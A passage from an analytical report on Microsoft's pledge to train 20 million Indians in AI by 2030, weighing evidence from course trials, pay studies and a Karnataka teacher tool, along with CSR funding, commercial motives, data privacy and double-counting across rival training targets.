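Trials of AI courses are newer and mostly measure skills instead of jobs. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested four lessons that taught first-year programming students in Canada to ask a chatbot for explanations instead of answers. The researchers randomly assigned 1,024 students to one lesson each, and 431 completed every stage. The simplest lesson was a two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor. In the most demanding one, students wrote a full prompt piece by piece, with automated feedback on what was missing.

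The researchers scored the students' prompts before and after the lesson. Scores rose by 8 percentage points after the reminder and by 51 points after the writing exercise. The students still had the skill six weeks later, when they wrote a prompt on paper during their final exam.

However, the four groups' marks in that exam did not differ, so the students who became much better at prompting did not become better programmers as a result. Because all four groups had some kind of lesson, the trial doesn't show how students would have done without one.

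The training in this trial resembles Microsoft's shortest online lessons, although the students were at university and most were studying computer science. The results suggest that how a course is taught matters a great deal. Someone who watches a video about prompts may learn far less than someone who writes several prompts and gets comments on them.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) also found a modest benefit from a short course. People who took it scored 55.2 on a scale of AI literacy, against 51.4 for people who didn't. They did better on data and on how AI works, but not significantly better on ethics, on detecting AI or on recognising its attempts to persuade them. Microsoft says it wants to teach responsible use as well as basic skills, and this result suggests that teaching basic skills doesn't automatically teach responsible use.

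### Does AI training raise pay?

The best evidence on pay comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official earnings records. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are likely to be useful. Many employers encouraged staff to use AI and arranged training, which increased use. About 30% of employees had taken some AI training, according to The Decoder's *Chatbots like ChatGPT have not led to significant changes in wages*. Workers saved an average of 2.8% of their work time, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week.

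On average, they did not earn more as a result. In a later version of the study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out an average effect of more than 2% on earnings or hours two years after the launch of ChatGPT. Chatbots had changed which tasks people did, and some users had moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to affect average earnings.

The Danish study covers chatbot use in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a course. The workers could also use AI in their jobs straight away, unlike many of Microsoft's trainees in India. If AI has barely changed pay in offices that provide both tools and training, a short course alone probably won't change it much for someone whose employer provides neither.

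AI skills may still help a person get hired. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026) reports a hiring experiment in which candidates with AI skills had better prospects. A Microsoft credential could therefore help jobseekers even if it has no effect on the pay of people already in work, provided Indian employers recognise it and believe it represents real skill.

### Do trained teachers use AI in their teaching?

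Researchers usually evaluate AI courses for teachers by asking them how confident they feel at the end. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked instead at what 87 college and university teachers did. The teachers took an online course designed to last nine weeks at about four hours a week, more than twice the 15 hours of courses Microsoft offers teachers with ISTE+ASCD.

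During the course, the teachers built 214 chatbots for their own work. The researchers followed the chatbots for up to a year and a half and found that students or other intended users tried 36 of them, or 17%. Sharing a chatbot was voluntary, so this is a reasonable result, but most of the chatbots never got beyond the course.

The teachers were better at telling a chatbot what to do than what to avoid. Only half of the chatbots had limits that the teacher wrote, such as an instruction not to give students the final answer. Fewer than 10% of the prompts that teachers edited dealt with the risk that AI makes things up. Teachers also tended to test only normal use, and 74% of users' later attempts to misuse the chatbots were of kinds that nobody had tested.

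Indian schoolteachers who take Microsoft's courses will mostly prepare lessons with Copilot and may never build a chatbot. They will still need to spot mistakes and anticipate what children will do, which the teachers in this study found hard even after a longer course.

Students can benefit when teachers adapt AI to their own classes. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes an experiment with 7,200 students in which researchers encouraged instructors to design whatever AI tools they thought would help, and students did better in supervised exams as a result. The experiment tested the tools, not a training course, and university instructors have far more freedom than most Indian schoolteachers. But it supports the idea that teachers should learn to judge and adapt AI, not just operate one product.

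The students in that trial learned more but were no more satisfied with their courses. This is a reason to be careful with another figure on Microsoft's progress page, a "net promoter score" of 85% for its AI training. The score measures how willing learners are to recommend a course, which may have little to do with how much they learned.

### Shiksha copilot in Karnataka

The most relevant Indian study of teachers is about Shiksha copilot, the lesson-planning tool that Microsoft has promoted to teachers. Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues studied 1,043 government-school teachers in Karnataka between December 2024 and March 2025 (*Shiksha Copilot*, 2025). Five of the nine researchers worked for Microsoft, so the study isn't independent.

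The teachers had three hours of training and could then ask a mentor for help by phone, by WhatsApp or in person. After three months, they reported spending about two hours less a week planning lessons. Their stress from teaching demands fell by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. Much of the time saved was on the written lesson plans that Karnataka's teachers must submit in a set format. These used to take 45 to 90 minutes each, but with the tool, most teachers finished one in under 15 minutes.

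Teachers rated about 85% of the plans "very good", though they liked the Kannada ones less than the English ones. Some said in interviews that they now used more classroom activities, because the plans gave them ideas that needed no equipment. Staff shortages and administrative work limited how much else they could change.

Several limitations make these results less reliable. The study had no control group, so some of the change could be due to the time of year. For example, teachers may plan fewer new lessons as final exams approach. Only 406 teachers completed both surveys, and those who liked the tool may have been more likely to reply. About 60% of users made all their plans on a single day. The researchers also didn't measure whether pupils learned more.

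The study is also probably weak evidence about AI training. Experienced teachers had checked and corrected the lesson plans before anyone else saw them. Only 146 of the 1,043 teachers could use AI to write new plans or ask the chatbots questions, while the others mainly received ready-made plans that they could edit by hand. The time saved therefore came mostly from good material that followed the state's textbooks. A teacher who learns to use the ordinary version of Copilot would have to write the prompts and check the results on their own.

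The study does support one part of Microsoft's approach, giving teachers something that solves a problem they already have. One science teacher expected the training to be "one more headache" but was pleased because the tool reduced work. It also worked on phones, which 88% of the teachers used. Microsoft's teacher programme may have more effect if state governments combine it with a tool like this.

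### Will the skills last as AI changes?

None of these studies followed people for a year after a short AI course, so the evidence is indirect. The Canadian trial is somewhat encouraging because its students still wrote better prompts after six weeks, even for a programming topic they had never studied. They had learned to explain their level, say where they were stuck and tell the chatbot what not to reveal, skills that would be useful with almost any AI system.

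Other general skills should also last. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes competence with AI as a set of practical habits, including writing precise requests and checking answers for accuracy and bias. People will need to check answers as long as AI makes mistakes, whichever product they use.

A course can also be worthwhile just by getting people started with AI, because they can keep learning from practice after the course is out of date. The Decoder reported that chatbot use in Denmark reached 83% in companies that encouraged it, and that the gap between men and women fell from 12 percentage points to 5.

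However, lessons about a particular product can become outdated quickly. Some of Microsoft's lessons for teachers are about its own tools, whose menus and features will change before 2030. Some advice about prompts has already become less useful. For example, the course that Xiao, Wang and colleagues studied taught teachers to tell a chatbot to reason step by step, though only 2% of the teachers' prompts did so. Many newer models reason this way without being asked.

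A credential may also lose value as more people earn it, because employers can learn much less about an applicant from a basic badge that millions of people hold than from a certificate that few applicants have.

Lessons on judging and checking AI are likely to stay useful for longer than lessons on where to click. People will probably need refresher courses too, but Microsoft's target gives it little reason to provide them, because training the same person again doesn't add to the number of people trained.

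### How Microsoft could find out

Microsoft could answer this question much better by starting its training in some districts a year before others. It could choose 120 districts where it plans to work with a state government and draw lots to decide which 60 go first. An outside research team would interview people in all 120 before the training starts and again a year later, just before the second group begins. Nobody would miss out permanently, and Microsoft can't train everyone at once.

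The researchers should follow everyone who signed up, including people who dropped out. If they interviewed only those who finished, they would be comparing the most determined people in one group with everybody in the other. They should also publish in advance what they plan to measure, which would depend on the trainees:

- For jobseekers, they could measure employment, hours and earnings.
- For officials, they could compare how long it takes to deal with an application and how many mistakes they make.
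- For teachers, they could observe lessons and test the pupils, using observers who don't know which schools have had the training.

The number of people researchers need to interview depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 40% of jobseekers would have work without the training and the course raises this to 45%. Interviewing 50 people in each of the 120 districts, or 6,000 in total, would give researchers roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if people in the same district are only slightly alike. Detecting an effect of two percentage points would take about 19,000 people, or about 0.1% of the 20 million, even if the lottery picked individuals rather than districts.

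Online lessons are harder to test this way because people in the waiting districts can take them too. Microsoft could instead send invitations and reminders to randomly chosen people and compare them with people who got none.

*Using Generative AI Well* describes a similar trial, planned for about 2,200 students in 74 schools. All the students will get the usual training in applying for jobs, and those in half the schools will first attend a 90-minute workshop on generative AI. The trial is about the move from school to work, so it should show whether such a short course can affect more than test scores.

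Microsoft also has experience with large experiments. For *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), it gave Copilot to randomly selected workers at 66 large firms to see how their work changed over six months. In India, it might also be able to use government data. The latest phase of PMKVY tracks people for a year after they earn a certificate through the Skill India Digital Hub, one of the platforms Microsoft wants its teacher programme to align with. The auditor found serious problems with the scheme's earlier records, so researchers would need to check a sample by phone.

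The teacher programme would be a good place to begin measuring the training's effects, since most of the two million teachers have probably not taken part yet. The longer Microsoft waits, the fewer untrained teachers there will be to compare with the trained ones.

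## What does Microsoft gain, and what are the objections?

Microsoft presents the training as a way to spread the benefits of AI. The company also stands to gain customers, developers who know its tools, and goodwill from the Indian government. It can pursue both aims at once, but they can conflict over what the courses teach and how Microsoft measures success.

### The case for wider use of AI

Smith and Crampton argued that people in the Global North use AI at roughly twice the rate of people in the Global South, and that the gap is growing. They compared this with unequal access to electricity, which added to the economic gap between rich and poor countries for more than a century. They wrote that AI offers "a real prospect for catch-up economic growth" if a young population uses it well.

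The comparison with electricity is a clearer argument for investing in infrastructure than for mass training. Electricians needed training, but most people learned to use electric light without a course.

An example that Nadella gave in Seattle in September 2026 raises the same issue. IANS's *India's AI dividend must reach everyone* (2026) reports that an Indian developer had combined a GPT model with language services so that a farmer could ask about a government scheme on WhatsApp. The system explained a subsidy in the farmer's language and tried to help with the paperwork. The developer needed considerable skill to build it. The farmer could use it without taking an AI course, although a short one might have helped the farmer notice a wrong answer.

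### Customers, developers and the government

India is a small market for Microsoft, but it is growing quickly. The company's main Indian subsidiary had revenue of $3.24 billion in the year to March 2025, up 27%, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft India revenue jumps 27 percent in FY25* (2025). That was just over 1% of Microsoft's worldwide revenue. Services made up 74% of the Indian total, up from 51% five years earlier, and most of their growth came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

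Microsoft earns money when organisations run AI applications on Azure, so it benefits if more Indians can build and use them. When the company opened its Hyderabad data centres, Puneet Chandok said India generates nearly 20% of the world's data but has only 3% of its data centre capacity. According to Bilkul Online's *Microsoft launches 4th cloud region in India* (2026), he called the difference "the largest opportunity of the decade for India" and expected businesses and government departments to adopt AI on a large scale.

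Trainees could also become Copilot users. Microsoft had more than 30 million paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats worldwide by mid-2026, according to Prokerala's *Microsoft Q4 revenue rises 18 pc to $90 billion* (2026). If 1% of the 20 million trainees later used a paid seat, that would add 200,000 seats, about as many as four Indian IT companies together agreed to take in December 2025. At an assumed price of $10 a month, those seats would bring in $24 million a year. Employers would buy most of them, so Microsoft may benefit mainly because companies can adopt Copilot more easily when their recruits already know it. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published figures on how many trainees later use its paid products.

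Developers often influence which tools their employers buy. India has 24 million developers on GitHub, and the number has grown by more than 26% a year since 2020. Smith and Crampton mentioned these developers' "readiness to use tools like GitHub Copilot", a paid product that helps people write code. By June 2026, Microsoft's Indian programmes had given credentials to 478,000 technology professionals.

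The Indian government is Microsoft's partner in the training, its customer and its regulator. Microsoft lists "influencing policy" among the methods of its social programmes in India, along with building capacity and driving action. It has also deployed five Azure AI systems that it counts as "digital public goods". Many people would welcome Microsoft persuading a ministry to add AI to a vocational course, but the same government makes the data protection and competition rules that Microsoft must follow.

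There is no public evidence that the training has won Microsoft a particular contract or a more lenient rule. Its agreement with the Directorate General of Training, which runs the national vocational institutes, is non-exclusive and doesn't require the directorate to buy anything.

### India's 2% rule and who pays

Indian law requires companies above a certain size to spend at least 2% of their average net profit over three years on corporate social responsibility (CSR). A bill before parliament in 2026 included a profit threshold of 100 million rupees (about $1.1 million) for this requirement, according to The Pioneer's *Parliamentary panel suggests recommendations on corporate laws amendment bill* (2026). Microsoft's main Indian subsidiary makes far more profit than that.

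Its published accounts allow a rough estimate of the minimum for the year to March 2025, which depends on profits in the previous three years. The company's after-tax profit was 4.98 billion rupees in the first year and 6.49 billion in the second, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Corporation India Posts 30 Pc Rise In Profit*, and 8.98 billion in the third, according to NewsDrum's *Microsoft Corp India profit rises 38 pc to Rs 898 crore*. Two percent of the average, 6.82 billion rupees, is 136 million.

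The legal calculation uses profit before tax, so the true minimum is higher. In the third and most profitable year, income exceeded expenses by about 12.2 billion rupees, 2% of which is 245 million. The minimum was therefore probably between 136 million and 245 million rupees, or $1.5 million to $2.8 million.

That is very little for a programme of this size. Microsoft needs to train about 2.9 million people a year to reach its target, so the whole amount would be between 50 cents and a dollar per person. The same subsidiary spent 3.19 billion rupees on advertising and promotion that year, at least 13 times as much.

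Microsoft may spend considerably more than this on training. Tofler, a company database, lists other Microsoft businesses in India, including GitHub, LinkedIn and a research laboratory, and the CSR rule applies to each company separately. The 2% is also a minimum. In the year to March 2024, 765 companies in India spent at least twice the legal requirement, according to *CSRs Next act* (2025), a report by the consultancy Sattva. Microsoft can also use money from its worldwide budget. But if it relies mainly on the legal minimum, it can only be spending very little on each of most trainees.

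The CSR minimum is low partly because the Indian subsidiary pays 70% of its revenue to its American parent in royalties for products such as Office and Azure. It paid 203 billion rupees in the year to March 2025, when its profit before tax was about 16.8 billion, based on figures in Inc42's *Microsoft India’s Profit Jumps 39% To INR 1,245 Cr In FY25*. A royalty one-tenth lower would have more than doubled that profit and raised the minimum by about 135 million rupees in each of the next three years. The subsidiary does have to pay for software developed abroad, so these figures don't show that the royalty is too high.

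It is unclear how much of the training CSR money pays for, but Microsoft's filings should help clarify this. A minister told the Rajya Sabha (2023), the upper house of parliament, that each company's CSR data are public on a government website.

CSR reports may also contain evidence on results. An independent agency must assess CSR projects worth 10 million rupees (about $113,000) or more at least a year after completion, and the company must disclose the assessment, according to Hyderabad Mail. This requirement applies only to companies with large CSR obligations, which may include Microsoft's main subsidiary.

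Under the Directorate General of Training's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), Microsoft pays a CSR grant to a nonprofit, which runs the training. The directorate receives no money but provides students and premises. Taxpayers therefore bear part of the cost, and that part doesn't appear in Microsoft's accounts.

### Do the courses mainly promote Microsoft products?

Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, argued in *Why Schools Should Exclusively Use Free Software* that companies give schools free copies of their programs to make pupils dependent on them, and compared this to handing out free cigarettes. His objection was to software in general, but it also applies to lessons on Copilot, which has a free basic version and paid versions.

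India's CSR rules address a similar problem by excluding a company's normal business and sponsorship intended to market its products. A grant to a nonprofit that teaches programming seems clearly acceptable. A lesson that mostly demonstrates Copilot is closer to what the rules exclude, though that doesn't mean Microsoft has broken them or paid for such lessons with CSR money. Sattva found that foreign companies in India tend to align their CSR closely with their business goals, and regarded this as a strength.

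The best reply is that learners have to practise on some product. Many offices use Word and Excel. Someone who learns to write a clear request or check an answer in Copilot can do the same in another chatbot. Much of Microsoft's material is also general, and the year-long AI Programming Assistant course teaches Python, which no single company controls.

The objection is strongest for the short courses, where demonstrating one product can take up most of the time. Microsoft could largely address it by having learners try each exercise in two companies' chatbots and compare the results.

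### Should public bodies endorse a company's training?

UNESCO's 2023 *Global Education Monitoring Report* called the education technology industry's growing influence on policy a cause for concern. When a ministry promotes a company's course, students and teachers may assume that officials compared it with the alternatives and chose the best.

The vocational training agreement shows how such support can grow. In the Directorate General of Training's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023), the directorate was to approve the project, fit it into the timetable and provide training space. The 2024 version added several things:

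- circulars and directives telling institutes to support the programmes
- publicity to persuade students to take part
- approval for the training to count towards formal vocational credits
- certificates carrying the names of both Microsoft and the directorate

Both versions also allow joint publicity, such as a case study on "why Company has chosen Microsoft's technology solutions". "Company" means the directorate, so Microsoft was evidently using a standard form for business customers. The directorate must approve any publicity in writing, and neither side is legally obliged to carry out the activities the agreement describes.

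Students benefit from official support too. Employers may value a certificate more if it has the government's name on it, and a course is more useful if it earns formal credit. Officials can also check the curriculum before students see it.

The endorsement is fair if other companies and nonprofits can get the same treatment. The agreement allows this, since the directorate may work with anyone. The directorate could help by publishing the standard a course must meet to carry its name.

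### Is pupils' and teachers' data safe?

In *How Dare They Peep into My Private Life?* (2022), Human Rights Watch investigated educational apps that governments recommended during the pandemic. It found that DIKSHA, the Indian government's school platform, could collect children's precise location. The finding is about DIKSHA and not Microsoft's courses, but Microsoft wants its teacher programme to work with the platform.

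Training can expose personal data. The organiser collects names, contact details and test results, which could leak. Teachers may also paste pupils' marks or family circumstances into a chatbot while practising, and this is probably the greater risk for children.

Microsoft's lessons for teachers cover privacy, and Smith and Crampton promised to protect it. They also wrote that customers keep control of their innovations and intellectual property. That is useful for a company with trade secrets, but a parent can't learn from it what happens to a child's test results. The vocational training agreement has a long clause on confidential business information but none specifically on trainees' personal data, though a later contract could include one.

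Google's agreement with Maharashtra raises similar questions. According to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Signs Pact With Google To Train Over 4 Lakh Teachers* (2026), Google will give teachers "secure digital identities". The state's education minister, Dadaji Bhuse, said that safeguards were in place and that the state would supervise the whole programme, but the article doesn't describe the safeguards.

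### Do large targets reward quantity over quality?

Debjani Ghosh has criticized companies that do "one-shot skilling" and move on. Her criticism applies well beyond small businesses, because a target of 20 million people gives a company a reason to prefer short courses to long ones.

Microsoft can reply that it publishes more than the headline number. By June 2026, about 53% of the 7.69 million learners it had engaged in India had earned a credential, a respectable share for a programme taught so much online. There is also a good argument for giving many people a little training, because someone who has never used AI may gain a lot from the first hour, and some of these people will go on to a longer course.

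But a credential can come from a beginner's course, so even these figures don't measure how much people learned. Microsoft could answer the objection by also setting a target for long courses, such as one million people with at least 100 hours of training. It would then have a reason to expand the courses that are hardest to run.

### Will there be jobs for the trainees?

Training doesn't create vacancies, and AI may reduce the number of entry-level technology jobs. NITI Aayog, the government think tank, warned in its 2025 *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* that employment in India's technology services industry could fall from 7.5–8 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment had fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software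 development. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations.

The best reply also comes from NITI Aayog, which estimated that India could gain up to 4 million jobs in five years if it acts quickly, including by training people in AI. A shortage of entry-level jobs also makes it more important for each applicant to have useful skills. Nadella said in Seattle that people need direct experience of how AI changes their work. He also said India needs to create distinctive products for the world and admitted, "We've not yet had that breakthrough."

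Even the optimistic estimate is only one new job for every five people Microsoft plans to train. Most trainees will have to use AI in the jobs they already have, or in occupations outside the technology industry. This is less of a problem for officials and teachers than for engineering students, who may hope a credential will get them their first job. Microsoft and its partners should be honest with those students about their chances.

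### How large is 20 million in India?

India had about 643 million workers in 2023–24, according to the Reserve Bank of India's KLEMS database, which the government uses for its employment figures. Twenty million is about 3% of that number, but the share of workers trained will be lower because many trainees are still at school or college. If half of the trainees are students, Microsoft will train about 1.6% of the workforce.

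The target is also small next to the number of Indians who already use AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that ChatGPT alone had 100 million weekly users in India, five times Microsoft's target for 2030. Most of them presumably learned without a formal course. Microsoft's training will make the most difference if it reaches people who wouldn't otherwise try AI, or teaches existing users skills they are unlikely to pick up on their own, such as how to check an answer.

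### Rival pledges and people counted twice

Microsoft's target is much larger than those of its rivals. SAP aims to train two million Indians by 2030, a tenth of Microsoft's number, and announced new programmes towards that goal in October 2026. SAP, which includes employees in its count, had reached about 13% of its goal, or 260,000 people, according to Rediff's *SAP's Ambitious Plan To Upskill 2 Million Indians In AI By 2030* (2026).

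Google's agreement with Maharashtra is ambitious, though it covers only teachers in one state. Google is to train more than 400,000 of them in 18 months, in Marathi, Hindi and English, at no charge to the state. It will first train selected teachers, who will then train their colleagues. By comparison, Microsoft had given credentials to 243,000 educators in all of India by June 2026. Google also has a commercial interest, since the programme promotes the use of its AI tools in schools.

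The government's largest AI course is YUVA AI for All, which IndiaAI launched in November 2025. It is free, takes about four and a half hours and is meant for 10 million people.

| Organisation | Number of people | Who they are | What they are to receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20 million by 2030 | People in India | "Essential AI skills" |
| IndiaAI | 10 million | Anyone in India | An introductory course of about 4.5 hours |
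| SAP | 2 million by 2030 | People in India, including employees | "AI-ready skills" |
| Google | More than 400,000 in 18 months | Teachers in Maharashtra | Training in AI and digital skills |

These targets add up to more than 32 million, but the number of different people will be lower because several organisations can count the same person. The clearest case is AI Careers for Women, which Microsoft and SAP jointly support, so a student who completes it could count towards both companies' targets. If she then takes the government's course, she could be counted a third time. A teacher could also be counted twice after learning to use Google's tools at school and later taking a Microsoft course online.

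Microsoft may also count some people more than once on its progress page. The figures for six groups, including students, officials and technology professionals, add up to 4.88 million, but the page lists only 4.08 million learners with credentials. Either some people belong to more than one group, or some of the group figures include learners without a credential.

Each organisation can reasonably count a person it has helped to train, so overlap between their totals isn't necessarily misleading. But if a state government or a journalist adds the totals together to show how many Indians have AI skills, some people will be counted more than once. A survey that tests a random sample of the population would give a much better estimate.
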